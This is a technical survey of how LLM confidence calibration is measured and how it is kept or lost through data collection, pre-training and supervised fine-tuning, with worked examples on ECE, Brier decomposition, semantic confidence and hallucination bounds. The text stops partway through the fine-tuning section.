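# Uncertainty quantification across the model pipeline: where calibration is kept or lost, and how interventions interact

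## Calibration, confidence signals and the stages of a model's life

Uncertainty quantification is the part of statistics and machine learning that estimates how much a prediction can be trusted. A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For such a model, the estimate is usually a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the estimated probability that an answer is right. The confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right, so that about 70% of answers with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. The model is overconfident if fewer are correct and underconfident if more are. One of the standard measures for evaluating such confidences, the Brier score, comes from a 1950 article in a weather journal.

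Developers build a language model in steps. They collect text, train a network on it, tune the network on example answers and feedback, choose how it will produce answers, and often shrink or update it later. Any of these steps can change the model's accuracy, its confidence, or both, and the two do not necessarily change together. Calibration can therefore be lost at a step whose designers did not consider confidence.

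Accuracy alone does not show whether a model is less confident when it is wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are both right 90% of the time. If only one of them is less confident on the 10% it gets wrong, its users can check those answers, while confidence does not help users of the other model find its errors.

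### What the usual measures capture and miss

All the common measures take the same two inputs for each answer $i$: a confidence $c_i$, and a verdict $z_i$ that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a sum or a multiple-choice question the verdict is easy to get. For an essay it is not, and it is not obvious what the confidence should refer to either. Given both inputs, perfect calibration means

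$$\Pr(z = 1 \mid c) = c$$

for every confidence that occurs.

An exact value such as 0.7312 rarely occurs twice, so nobody can check this condition value by value. The expected calibration error (ECE) works around the difficulty by sorting $N$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence and averaging the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, weighted by the bin's size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

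The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) works through a toy set of 30 predictions. One bin holds 11 of them, with a mean confidence of 0.75, but only 5 are right, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.30. The ECE across all bins is 0.21.

Overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out, and according to the survey, changing the number of bins can greatly change the ECE of the same predictions. A worse defect is that ECE can be low even when the confidences carry no information. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, describes the extreme case, in which replacing every confidence with the model's overall accuracy reduces ECE to zero but leaves every answer with the same confidence.

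The Brier score and log loss avoid the bins and compare each confidence directly with its verdict:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[z_i \ln c_i + (1 - z_i)\ln(1 - c_i)\bigr]$$

Lower is better for both. (Some authors, including those of the survey, keep Brier's original sum over all classes, which is twice as large when there are two outcomes, so published figures are not always comparable.) Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that the expected score is best when the confidence equals the true probability. For the Brier score this takes one line to show. If an answer is right with probability $q$ and carries confidence $c$, the expected score is

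$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

and the first term vanishes only at $c = q$. The drawback of a proper score is that it is a single number. A poor one may mean that the confidence values are wrong, or that they fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the score does not tell which. Log loss has a further quirk: it grows without limit as the confidence in a wrong answer approaches 1, so a handful of confident errors can dominate the average.

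Discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, has its own measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all leaves it unchanged, and it can't detect overconfidence. The related prediction-rejection ratio measures how much discarding answers from the least confident upwards, rather than at random, improves the quality of those that remain, as a fraction of the improvement from a perfect ranking.

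*CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after reasoning, reports ECE, Brier score and AUROC side by side because a model can do well on one and badly on another. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that none of these metrics shows whether a model's confidence changes when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning.

### Calibration error and refinement error

The one-line calculation above also shows how to take the Brier score apart. Suppose a model uses $K$ distinct confidence levels, gives level $c_k$ to $n_k$ answers, and gets a share $a_k$ of those right. Then, in the form that *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) uses,

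$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} n_k (c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} n_k\, a_k(1 - a_k)}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

Calibration error measures how far each confidence level is from the share of correct answers at that level. Refinement error measures how much correct and incorrect answers are mixed within each level, and it is zero only if the answers at every level are all correct or all incorrect.

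A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and gives a confidence of 0.8 every time scores $0.6 \times 0.2^2 + 0.4 \times 0.8^2 = 0.28$. Recalibration, which maps a finished model's confidence to better values using held-out labelled data, would move 0.8 to 0.6 and lower the score to 0.24. It can't lower the score further because the model gives every question the same confidence. A second model, also 60% accurate, gives 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half, and is right on 90% and 30% of them respectively. Its score is $0.5 \times 0.09 + 0.5 \times 0.21 = 0.15$. The last row of the table adds a model that sorts the questions into the same two halves but gives them 0.95 and 0.75.

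| Confidence given | ECE | Brier | Calibration error | Refinement error | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 or 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 or 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The model in the last row has the worst ECE of the four, and its Brier score is worse than that of the constant 0.6. It is still a far better starting point than either constant, because relabelling its two levels as 0.9 and 0.3 gives it a Brier score of 0.15, the same as the row above. Selecting on ECE would reject it in favour of either constant.

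Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, turn this observation into a definition that holds for any proper scoring rule, including log loss. Refinement error is the lowest expected score that any function of the model's outputs can reach, and calibration error is the amount by which that function lowers the model's expected score. *Calibeating* (2022), a paper on forecasting, defines the two parts of the Brier score in the same way, using the best relabelling of each forecast. Recalibration can therefore remove calibration error, but it cannot separate cases that have the same confidence. It can also lose existing distinctions. For example, a map that sends both 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.6 keeps the ECE at zero but raises the Brier score from 0.15 to 0.24.

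The definition assumes the best possible function and unlimited data. Practical methods choose from a much smaller set of functions (temperature scaling, for instance, fits a single number) and fit them to limited data, so they usually leave some calibration error. The two errors also don't necessarily fall together during training. When Berta and colleagues tracked both in an image classifier, they reached their minimums at different points in the run.

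### Three signals of confidence

So far the confidence has been a given. A language model offers at least three candidates, and they can disagree about the same answer.

Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. The model generates each token in the light of the ones before it, so for a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens the probabilities multiply:

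$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Long answers get small values simply because they have more factors, and researchers often take the $T$-th root to compensate.

To measure semantic confidence, researchers sample the model many times on the same question, group the answers by meaning, and take the share of samples in the largest group. For example, "10 cents" and "a dime" count as the same answer, so if 14 of 20 samples have that meaning, the semantic confidence is 0.7.

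Stated confidence is the level of confidence a model writes when prompted for one, such as "I am 80% sure". It is the only one of these numbers that an ordinary user sees. A related technique, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether a proposed answer is true and uses the probability of the reply "True" as the measure of confidence.

Each signal depends on a different part of the model's behaviour, so a stage of training can harm one and leave another intact. If tuning teaches a model to phrase its answers in one fixed way, the probability of that wording rises, while the share of samples with that meaning may not change. If training favours an assertive tone, the written confidence figure may rise to 95% even though the samples are as divided as before. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, illustrate the difference with a small model. On an opinion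 question, its token probabilities were spread over many phrasings of a single stance, so they indicated doubt where there was hardly any. On a mathematics question, the samples agreed on a wrong answer, so semantic confidence was high, although the network's internal state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

Some evidence from inside the networks suggests that the signals are separate. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) locates well-calibrated information about accuracy along one direction in a model's internal activations and stated confidence along another, almost at right angles to it (a cosine similarity below 0.04). *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examined a model before and after training it to state its confidence. The changes were consistent with the pre-trained model already containing the relevant signal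 and the training altering only a late step that turns it into words. These findings make it plausible that one signal can be damaged without the other, but they do not establish how often a given stage causes this.

Studies disagree about which confidence signal is most accurate, so a statement that a model is well calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies the signal. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that token probabilities are generally well calibrated after pre-training, that later tuning degrades them, and that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities in tuned models. Of the studies described in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), one found stated confidence better than sampled probabilities, another found token confidence better on less common questions, and a third found agreement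 among samples better than stated confidence. The paper itself finds that which signal does best can depend on how one measures, even when the answers are the same. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds good semantic calibration in models that have had only pre-training, but limits the claim to that signal.

### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

A confidence of 0.5 can have two different causes. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or noise. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, give the example of the question "What is the capital of this country?" Without more context, even a perfect model could not settle on one answer. The other cause is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. A model may be uncertain about a recent experimental drug because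 its training text contained nothing reliable on the subject, and better data would help.

The usual way to separate them uses several models, or several plausible settings $\theta$ of one model's parameters. It splits the entropy $H$ of the averaged prediction, a measure of how spread out the prediction is, into the average entropy of the individual models and a term $I$ for their disagreement:

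$$H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\bigl[H[y \mid x, \theta]\bigr] + I[y; \theta \mid x]$$

The entropy of an averaged prediction is not enough on its own to distinguish ambiguity from missing knowledge, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) explain in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. If two models each split their probability evenly between two possible answers, they agree that the question is open, and the entire entropy of 1 bit counts as ambiguity. If one model is certain of the first answer and the other is certain of the second, the average is still fifty-fifty and the entropy is still 1 bit, but all of it comes from disagreement, which counts as missing knowledge.

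The method is hard to apply to language models because their parameters are too numerous, and often too inaccessible, to vary in this way. The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is also unstable. Liang and colleagues repeat a standard example in which two classes overlap when a single feature is measured but separate when a second is added, so what looked like irreducible noise was a gap in knowledge. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention for this reason. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, found the two kinds entangled in their benchmarks and treat the distinction as approximate.

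The distinction is still worth keeping because the remedies differ. A vague question calls for abstention or a request for clarification, while missing knowledge calls for a document search or more training. The measures defined earlier don't capture the distinction, because they score a confidence of 0.5 the same way whatever the source of the uncertainty.

### From two kinds of uncertainty to a life cycle

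Beigi, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking the Uncertainty* that the two-way split is too coarse for language models. They sort uncertainty by where it enters, mainly distinguishing operational uncertainty, which arises in building and running the model, from output uncertainty, which lies in the generated text.

Operational uncertainty arises at each stage of a model's life. In pre-training, it comes from the data (ambiguous words, shifting usage, errors, thin coverage, outdated or contaminated text, social bias) and from the choice of architecture and optimization method. In instruction tuning and alignment, it comes from disagreement among the annotators who supply examples and judgements, and from guidelines that allow more than one reading. At inference, when the model answers, it comes from questions unlike the training data and from the sampling settings. Output uncertainty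 covers answers that lack supporting evidence and answers that contain conflicting claims, such as a list of possible diagnoses with nothing to help a physician choose among them.

This scheme adds specific sources of uncertainty to the older split. "Missing knowledge" may correctly describe a model's uncertainty about a drug, but a developer still wouldn't know what to fix. The right fix depends on whether the corpus never mentioned the drug, annotators contradicted one another about it, or the question was in an unfamiliar format. But the scheme only lists possible sources and doesn't measure them. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that no method exists for working out how much each source contributes in a particular model, and none of the four families of confidence estimators they compare can identify a source.

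The scheme also has no stage for recalibration, compression or updates, and it says little about how trouble at one stage affects the next. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey of false statements in model output, goes a step further on the second point. It uses only three stages (data, training and inference) but treats errors as spreading between them. Tracing calibration takes a longer list:

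1. Data collection settles which facts and phrasings the model can learn from, and how often each appears.
2. Pre-training fits next-token probabilities to that text and produces the base model.
3. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues with the same loss on example answers, and so shifts the probabilities towards the content and style of those examples.
4. Preference tuning moves probability towards answers that people or a reward model prefer, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) moves it towards answers that pass an automatic check.
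5. Answering turns probabilities into text, and the prompt, the amount of reasoning and the sampling settings all affect the confidence that comes out.
6. Recalibration changes the reported confidence and leaves the model's knowledge as it was.
7. Compression makes the model smaller or cheaper to run, for instance by storing its parameters at lower precision, and so alters its outputs slightly.
8. Updates replace or retrain the model, possibly underneath a recalibration map that someone fitted to the old version.
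9. Use in a system hands the answer and its confidence to other components, such as a search tool or a second model, which act on them.

The order is typical, not fixed. A developer may compress a model before recalibrating it, and some products never go through recalibration at all.

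## Data and pre-training: why next-token prediction yields calibrated answers

Pre-training adjusts a network's parameters so that it gives high probability to each next token in its corpus. The loss is the log loss on that token, usually called cross-entropy. Summed over an answer $y$ to a question $x$, it becomes the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole answer:

$$\ell = -\sum_{t}\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = -\ln p(y \mid x)$$

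Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so calibrated token probabilities in a well-trained base model are not very surprising. Calibrated semantic confidence is harder to explain, because it adds up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning, and the loss has no term for meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran et al.) proposes a reason to expect semantic calibration anyway and tests it on a large set of models.

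### An adjustment that would lower the loss

Suppose that on questions where a model's semantic confidence is 0.7, its most common answer is right only 60% of the time. A simple fix is to lower the probability of every wording of that answer on those questions and raise the probability of all other responses in proportion.

Write $c$ for the semantic confidence and $a$ for the share of correct answers at that confidence. The repair multiplies the probability of each wording of the top answer by $e^{\tau}$, then divides all probabilities by $1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}$ so that they sum to 1 again. On average, the loss on these questions changes by

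$$\Delta(\tau) = -a\tau + \ln\bigl(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\bigr)$$

The slope of this expression at $\tau = 0$ is $c - a$, so if confidence and accuracy differ, a small step in the right direction lowers the loss. If they are equal, no step lowers it, because the curve is convex and already at its minimum. In the example, the best $\tau$ is about −0.44, which moves the confidence from 0.7 to 0.6 and lowers the average loss per question by 0.023.

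The paper's central theorem generalizes this calculation by allowing a different $\tau$ between −1 and 1 for each level of confidence. A model is locally loss-optimal if no such set of adjustments lowers its expected loss. Its semantic confidence is then perfectly calibrated on a given distribution of questions if and only if the model is locally loss-optimal on that distribution. The equivalence also holds approximately, so a model that is close to locally loss-optimal is close to perfectly calibrated, and vice versa.

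Even a model that has learned very little can satisfy local loss optimality, provided that adjusting its confidence would not lower its loss. Like recalibration, these adjustments do not change refinement error.

The theorem in this form covers only confidence in the most common answer. Calibrating the probabilities of all possible answers together would require a family of adjustments too large to learn from a realistic amount of data, and Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect pre-training to achieve it.

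### What the model has to predict before it writes

The theorem does not explain why pre-training would reach a state in which no such adjustment helps. The difficulty is that the adjustment applies to whole answers, while the model produces one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as the eventual answer, however it is worded, the model has to change the probabilities of the first token.

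Let $g_i$ be the probability, given the question and the tokens up to the $i$-th, that the finished answer will have the top meaning. The adjusted probabilities of the next token $z_i$ are then

$$\tilde p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \;\propto\; p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\bigl[1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g_i\bigr]$$

Suppose a model's semantic confidence in the answer "Paris" is 0.7 but should be 0.6. Opening with the token "Paris" settles the answer, so that token's probability has to fall by about 14%. Opening with "Rome" rules out "Paris", so its probability has to rise by a third. Opening with "The" begins a full sentence and leaves the chance of "Paris" at 0.7, so its probability doesn't change and the correction comes later in the sentence.

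To compute any of this, the model must estimate its semantic confidence before it writes anything. The theory therefore assumes that the model can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed across different meanings. It does not need to identify the correct one. This assumption is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but implausible for a problem that the model can solve only by writing out many steps, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after chain-of-thought reasoning.

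The full argument has three links, and the support for them is uneven:

| Link | Support |
|---|---|
| If the model can predict how its answers will divide, the adjustments are easy to learn | Proof of a weaker statement: given those predictions at each token, a small circuit on top of the model can compute the adjusted probabilities |
| Pre-training leaves no easily learned adjustment that would lower the loss | Assumption, backed by a proof of a related result for networks of slightly different sizes |
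| A model with no such adjustment left is calibrated | Full proof, in both directions |

The argument depends most on its middle link, because that link is a claim about what real training runs do. A small circuit can exist without gradient descent finding it. The assumption also has to hold on each set of questions separately, since a model could be overconfident on trivia and underconfident on arithmetic, and the two errors might cancel over the whole corpus. Nakkiran and colleagues reply that the adjustments can depend on the type of question as long as the model can recognize the type, which is easy when the sets differ as much as trivia and arithmetic do.

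### Base models on four sets of questions

Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. They used two sets of mathematics questions (GSM8K, which has grade-school word problems, and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, whose questions were chosen because earlier GPT models found them hard). Each prompt included five worked examples. They measured semantic confidence from 50 answers per question and compared it with how often the most common answer was right. They measured the gap with a smoothed ECE that avoids hard bin edges.

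The study includes over 650 such evaluations. Many of those with tuned models or chain-of-thought prompts were miscalibrated, but base models that answered directly were almost all well calibrated. Whether they replied with a single word or a full sentence made little difference, as one would expect if calibration depends on meaning rather than phrasing.

Size made no clear difference either. Models of a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated as the large ones, though far less accurate. Because developers rarely publish training details, the study uses accuracy as a stand-in for scale. It finds no correlation between accuracy and calibration error when base models answer directly. Earlier studies of token probabilities on multiple-choice questions found better calibration in larger models, so the result for semantic confidence may not hold for other signals.

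These results fit the theory, but another mechanism could also produce them. A more specific test uses a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra parameters that training adjusts while the original network stays fixed. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each GSM8K question from a base model, reduced each to its final number, and trained an adapter to produce those numbers directly from the question. The adapter's target was the model's own distribution of answers, including the wrong ones. They then measured how far the adapter's predictions were from the model's actual distribution on 2,000 held-out questions.

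They repeated this for five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and three answer styles. The base model was well calibrated where the adapter predicted the spread well. Both prediction and calibration were poor with chain-of-thought answers, and when the smallest model answered in full sentences. This last case shows that a small base model can be miscalibrated even without long reasoning, as the condition predicts.

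Fifteen configurations from one model family on one set of questions are limited evidence. Most of the failures occurred with chain-of-thought, so some other property of long reasoning could have caused them. However, the test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a developer could use it to forecast calibration on unlabelled questions.

### When confidence keeps rising during training

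In *Phases of Uncertainty*, Durai (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, with several random seeds and tracked its calibration during training. The models began cautious and relatively well calibrated, but in later phases their confidence rose and their calibration got worse, especially under distribution shift. Durai concludes that the final checkpoint (the last saved copy of the model) is not always the most reliable one to deploy.

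Distribution shift could account for part of the disagreement. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues applies only to questions that resemble the training text. A model can have no easy improvements left on its training corpus and still be badly overconfident on unfamiliar material.

When training stops may also affect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference in calibration between base models and image classifiers to training practice. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care about accuracy, which can keep improving while held-out loss rises, so they often train for longer and end up with an overconfident network. A GPT-2 run that continued past its lowest held-out loss would probably become overconfident too.

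Stopping in time does not fully guarantee calibration, because calibration error and refinement error need not fall together, as Berta and colleagues saw in an image classifier. If a stretch of training lowers refinement error by 0.10 and raises calibration error by 0.02, the loss still falls by 0.08, so a developer watching only the loss would not see that calibration got worse. An easy adjustment would lower the loss further, but training has not yet made it, so the assumption in the middle link would be false at that point in the run.

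Durai's result is consistent with both the theorem and the measurements on released base models, since those are different models at the end of their training. It does count against the stronger claim that next-token training keeps a model calibrated at every step. The theorem suggests a way to settle the question. At successive checkpoints, researchers could fit the best adjustment of semantic confidence on some held-out questions and measure how much it reduces loss on others. If the reduction grows late in training on familiar text, the theorem's assumption fails there, and the size of the reduction measures by how much.

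### Facts that appear once in the corpus

Next-token pre-training calibrates a model to its training text, so a widespread error gets a probability that matches how often it appears there. For that reason, Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised to see base models miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

Training a language model only on true statements would not prevent errors. Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for a simplified setting where training documents are drawn independently from one fixed distribution and each contains at most one fact. The facts are all true and arbitrary, meaning that no rule implies them. For example, what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary, but a model could learn rules that imply 572 is less than 120,523.

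The proof uses calibration in a slightly different sense from the one above. A model is calibrated if the statements that it generates with probability $z$ occur, on average, with frequency $z$ in real text. The argument then runs as follows:

1. New text will contain facts that were not in the corpus. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, puts their share of new text close to $\widehat{MF}$, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the corpus divided by the number of documents $n$.
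2. A calibrated model must give unseen statements about this much probability in total. If it only repeated its corpus, it would produce the known facts more often than they occur in real text.
3. The model cannot tell the true unseen statements from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous. Nearly all of the probability it gives to unseen statements therefore goes to false ones.

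With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of corpus, and if unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true, the simplest version of the result is

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose a corpus has one million documents, 200,000 of which contain a fact found nowhere else, and there are 100,000 plausible falsehoods for every true fact. For a perfectly calibrated model, the bound is $0.20 - 0.003 - 0.007 = 0.19$, so at least 19% of the statements it generates are false. With a miscalibration of 0.15, the bound drops to 0.04. A model can avoid these errors only by giving up calibration in this sense.

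The formula also shows when the bound is vacuous. With only 1,000 documents, the last term is 0.22, which is enough to make the bound vacuous. The bound is also vacuous for birthdays, because each right date has just 364 wrong alternatives, which makes the third term 0.82. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the original bound also becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

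Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reach a more general bound by treating generation as a classification problem. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. Mix valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, half and half with errors drawn uniformly from $E$. Now use the language model as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$ and rejects it otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the misclassification rate (the subscript stands for "Is it valid?"), the rate at which the model generates errors satisfies

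$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to accepted statements and their share of real text.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of misclassification separately. Every error that the classifier wrongly accepts has a probability above $1/|E|$ under the model, so together the accepted errors make up at least as much of the model's output as of a uniform draw from $E$. The valid statements that the classifier wrongly rejects make up some share of real text, and the model gives rejected statements as a group the same share, to within $\delta$. There are only $|V|$ valid statements, and each rejected one has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so they account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's share. The rest must fall on errors.

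No pattern reveals a birthday that is missing from the corpus, so the best a classifier can do is reject every unseen date. Suppose unseen facts account for 20% of the true birthday statements in new text. The classifier then gets 10% of the mixture wrong, and the bound gives an error rate of 20%, less small corrections. This agrees with Kalai and colleagues' rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the corpus, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Their full analysis also covers models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

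The quantity $\delta$ connects this bound to the theory of semantic confidence. If we multiply the probabilities of all accepted statements by $e^{\tau}$ and renormalize, the slope of the loss at $\tau = 0$ has magnitude $\delta$, by the same calculation as for the most common answer. A large $\delta$ would mean that this simple adjustment could still lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues also treat $\delta$ as a measure of miscalibration and argue that it is small after pre-training.

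The same training produces both calibrated answers and unavoidable errors, and the two are compatible. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its answers evenly over 365 dates. Its semantic confidence in each date is about 0.003 and it is right about that often, so it is calibrated even though it is nearly always wrong. Sampling the model many times reveals this uncertainty because the dates vary, but a single reply shows only one specific date.

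Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that recur in its corpus, such as the titles of published papers, or to fail at arithmetic. When models make these errors, there must be another cause, such as limited capacity. Errors on arbitrary facts are not inevitable in a finished product, since a developer can let the model consult a database or train it further, which makes it somewhat less calibrated. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested this trade-off experimentally and found that deliberately miscalibrating a model, by concentrating probability on facts it had learned well, reduced its false statements.

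Duplicating documents lowers the Good–Turing estimate of missing facts, $\widehat{MF}$, without reducing the share that is missing. If every document appeared twice in the corpus, no fact would appear exactly once and $\widehat{MF}$ would be zero. The estimate works only for independent documents, so many machine-written paraphrases of the same sources would also make it too low. Removing duplicates before counting the facts that appear once makes the estimate more reliable.

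### Noisy labels and the network's starting point

The bounds assume error-free text. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the data to raise error rates, but they do not work out how noise affects confidence. *ProSelfLC* (2022) provides some evidence from image classifiers. It trained a small and a larger network (ShuffleNetV2 and ResNet18) on data in which a share of the labels was random. Before the networks began to fit the wrong labels, they were strongly underconfident, and more noise made them less confident still. The study also found only a small miscalibration on test images, despite large overconfidence on the mislabelled training images and large underconfidence on the correctly labelled ones.

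Calibration also depends on the amount of training data. Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, trained networks of two to six layers on between 500 and 32,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Calibration error was larger with less data and in deeper networks, and the error was nearly always overconfidence.

Cheon and Paik trace part of this overconfidence to the network's random initial parameters. With ten classes, an untrained network should give each class a probability of 10%, but a randomly initialized one already gives some classes much more. They therefore train the network briefly on pure noise before training it on real images as usual. Each step uses newly drawn random pixel values and random labels, independent of each other. Since the pixels don't help predict the labels, the loss is lowest when the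 network gives each class 10%, and its confidence settles near that level on all inputs.

Networks prepared in this way had lower calibration error at every depth and every amount of data, with the largest gain for deep networks trained on few images. They were also more accurate, which could by itself have explained the better calibration, so Cheon and Paik compared networks at points in training where their accuracy was the same. The prepared networks were still better calibrated. They were also less confident than ordinary networks on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, and their confidence separated familiar from unfamiliar images better.

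The work comes from KAIST, a South Korean university, and a version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026 as *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration*. In its press release *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”* (2026), KAIST links the method to false statements by generative AI and expects it to suit nearly all deep learning models, but names no generative model on which the team tried it. The main experiments in the preprint used plain feedforward networks with 256 units per layer. Cheon and Paik acknowledge there that they did not test large language models. They are confident the method will carry over because such models also output probabilities.

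That is weak evidence for the prediction. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibration depends on whether training has already made the easy reductions in held-out loss, and a network with plenty of data can make them even from a poor starting point. The noise phase helped most when data were scarce relative to the size of the network. A language model trained on a very large corpus and stopped near its lowest held-out loss may gain much less from it.

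Starting from a network already trained on other images also improves calibration. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) compared image classifiers trained from scratch with pre-trained ones. It found that pre-training cut calibration error, measured as the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, by more than half on every dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, fitting a single number through temperature scaling reduced the pre-trained classifier's error further, from 4.15 to 3.55.

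## Supervised fine-tuning: why the effect goes either way

Supervised fine-tuning trains a base model to follow instructions or do a particular job, using example answers that developers collect from people or another model. It uses the same loss as pretraining, which leaves base models well calibrated when they answer directly, but it can still worsen calibration because the data are different. A fine-tuning set is small, so developers usually train the model on it several times. It covers a narrow range of questions, may contain facts that the base model never learned, and often uses a chat format that is new to the model.

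### Repeated passes over a small dataset

Log loss is lowest at calibrated confidence only while the answers are new to the model. Suppose that, on a group of questions, a model's most common answer has confidence $c = 0.6$ and is right with frequency $a = 0.6$. The slope of the loss is $c - a$, as for a base model, so on the first pass the slope is zero and changing the confidence does not lower the loss. By the fifth pass, the model may have memorized the examples. Its answers to the training questions are then always right, so $a = 1$, and the loss keeps falling until the confidence reaches 1.

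Raising the confidence from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the training loss by 0.41 per question. If the higher confidence carries over to new questions, where the model is still right 60% of the time, it raises the loss by 0.31 per question. The model is then close to locally loss-optimal on its training examples but far from it on new ones.

Training on a narrow dataset can harm calibration even on the first pass through the data. If a developer fine-tunes a model only on translation, the loss doesn't measure the model's confidence in arithmetic. The model uses the same parameters for both tasks, so training on translation can raise or lower that confidence.

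### Facts that the base model never gets right

Memorization does more damage when the facts are new to the model. On a first pass, the model minimizes its loss on a birthday it has never seen by spreading its probability over all the dates. It can lower the loss further only by memorizing the date. Unknown facts should therefore do little harm at first and more harm later, and an early controlled experiment found this pattern.

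Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used a Google base model, PaLM 2-S, and short questions about facts from Wikidata. To test what the model knew, they wrote ten prompts for each question, each with different worked examples, and took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples from each prompt. They called a fact unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, as they were for 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

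The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the data), when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts made almost no difference at that point. After 50 epochs the model had memorized everything, and the damage grew with the share of unknown facts. A simple regression described the results well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

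$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$|D|$ is the size of the dataset, and the two $N$s are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. Learning an unknown fact lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it.

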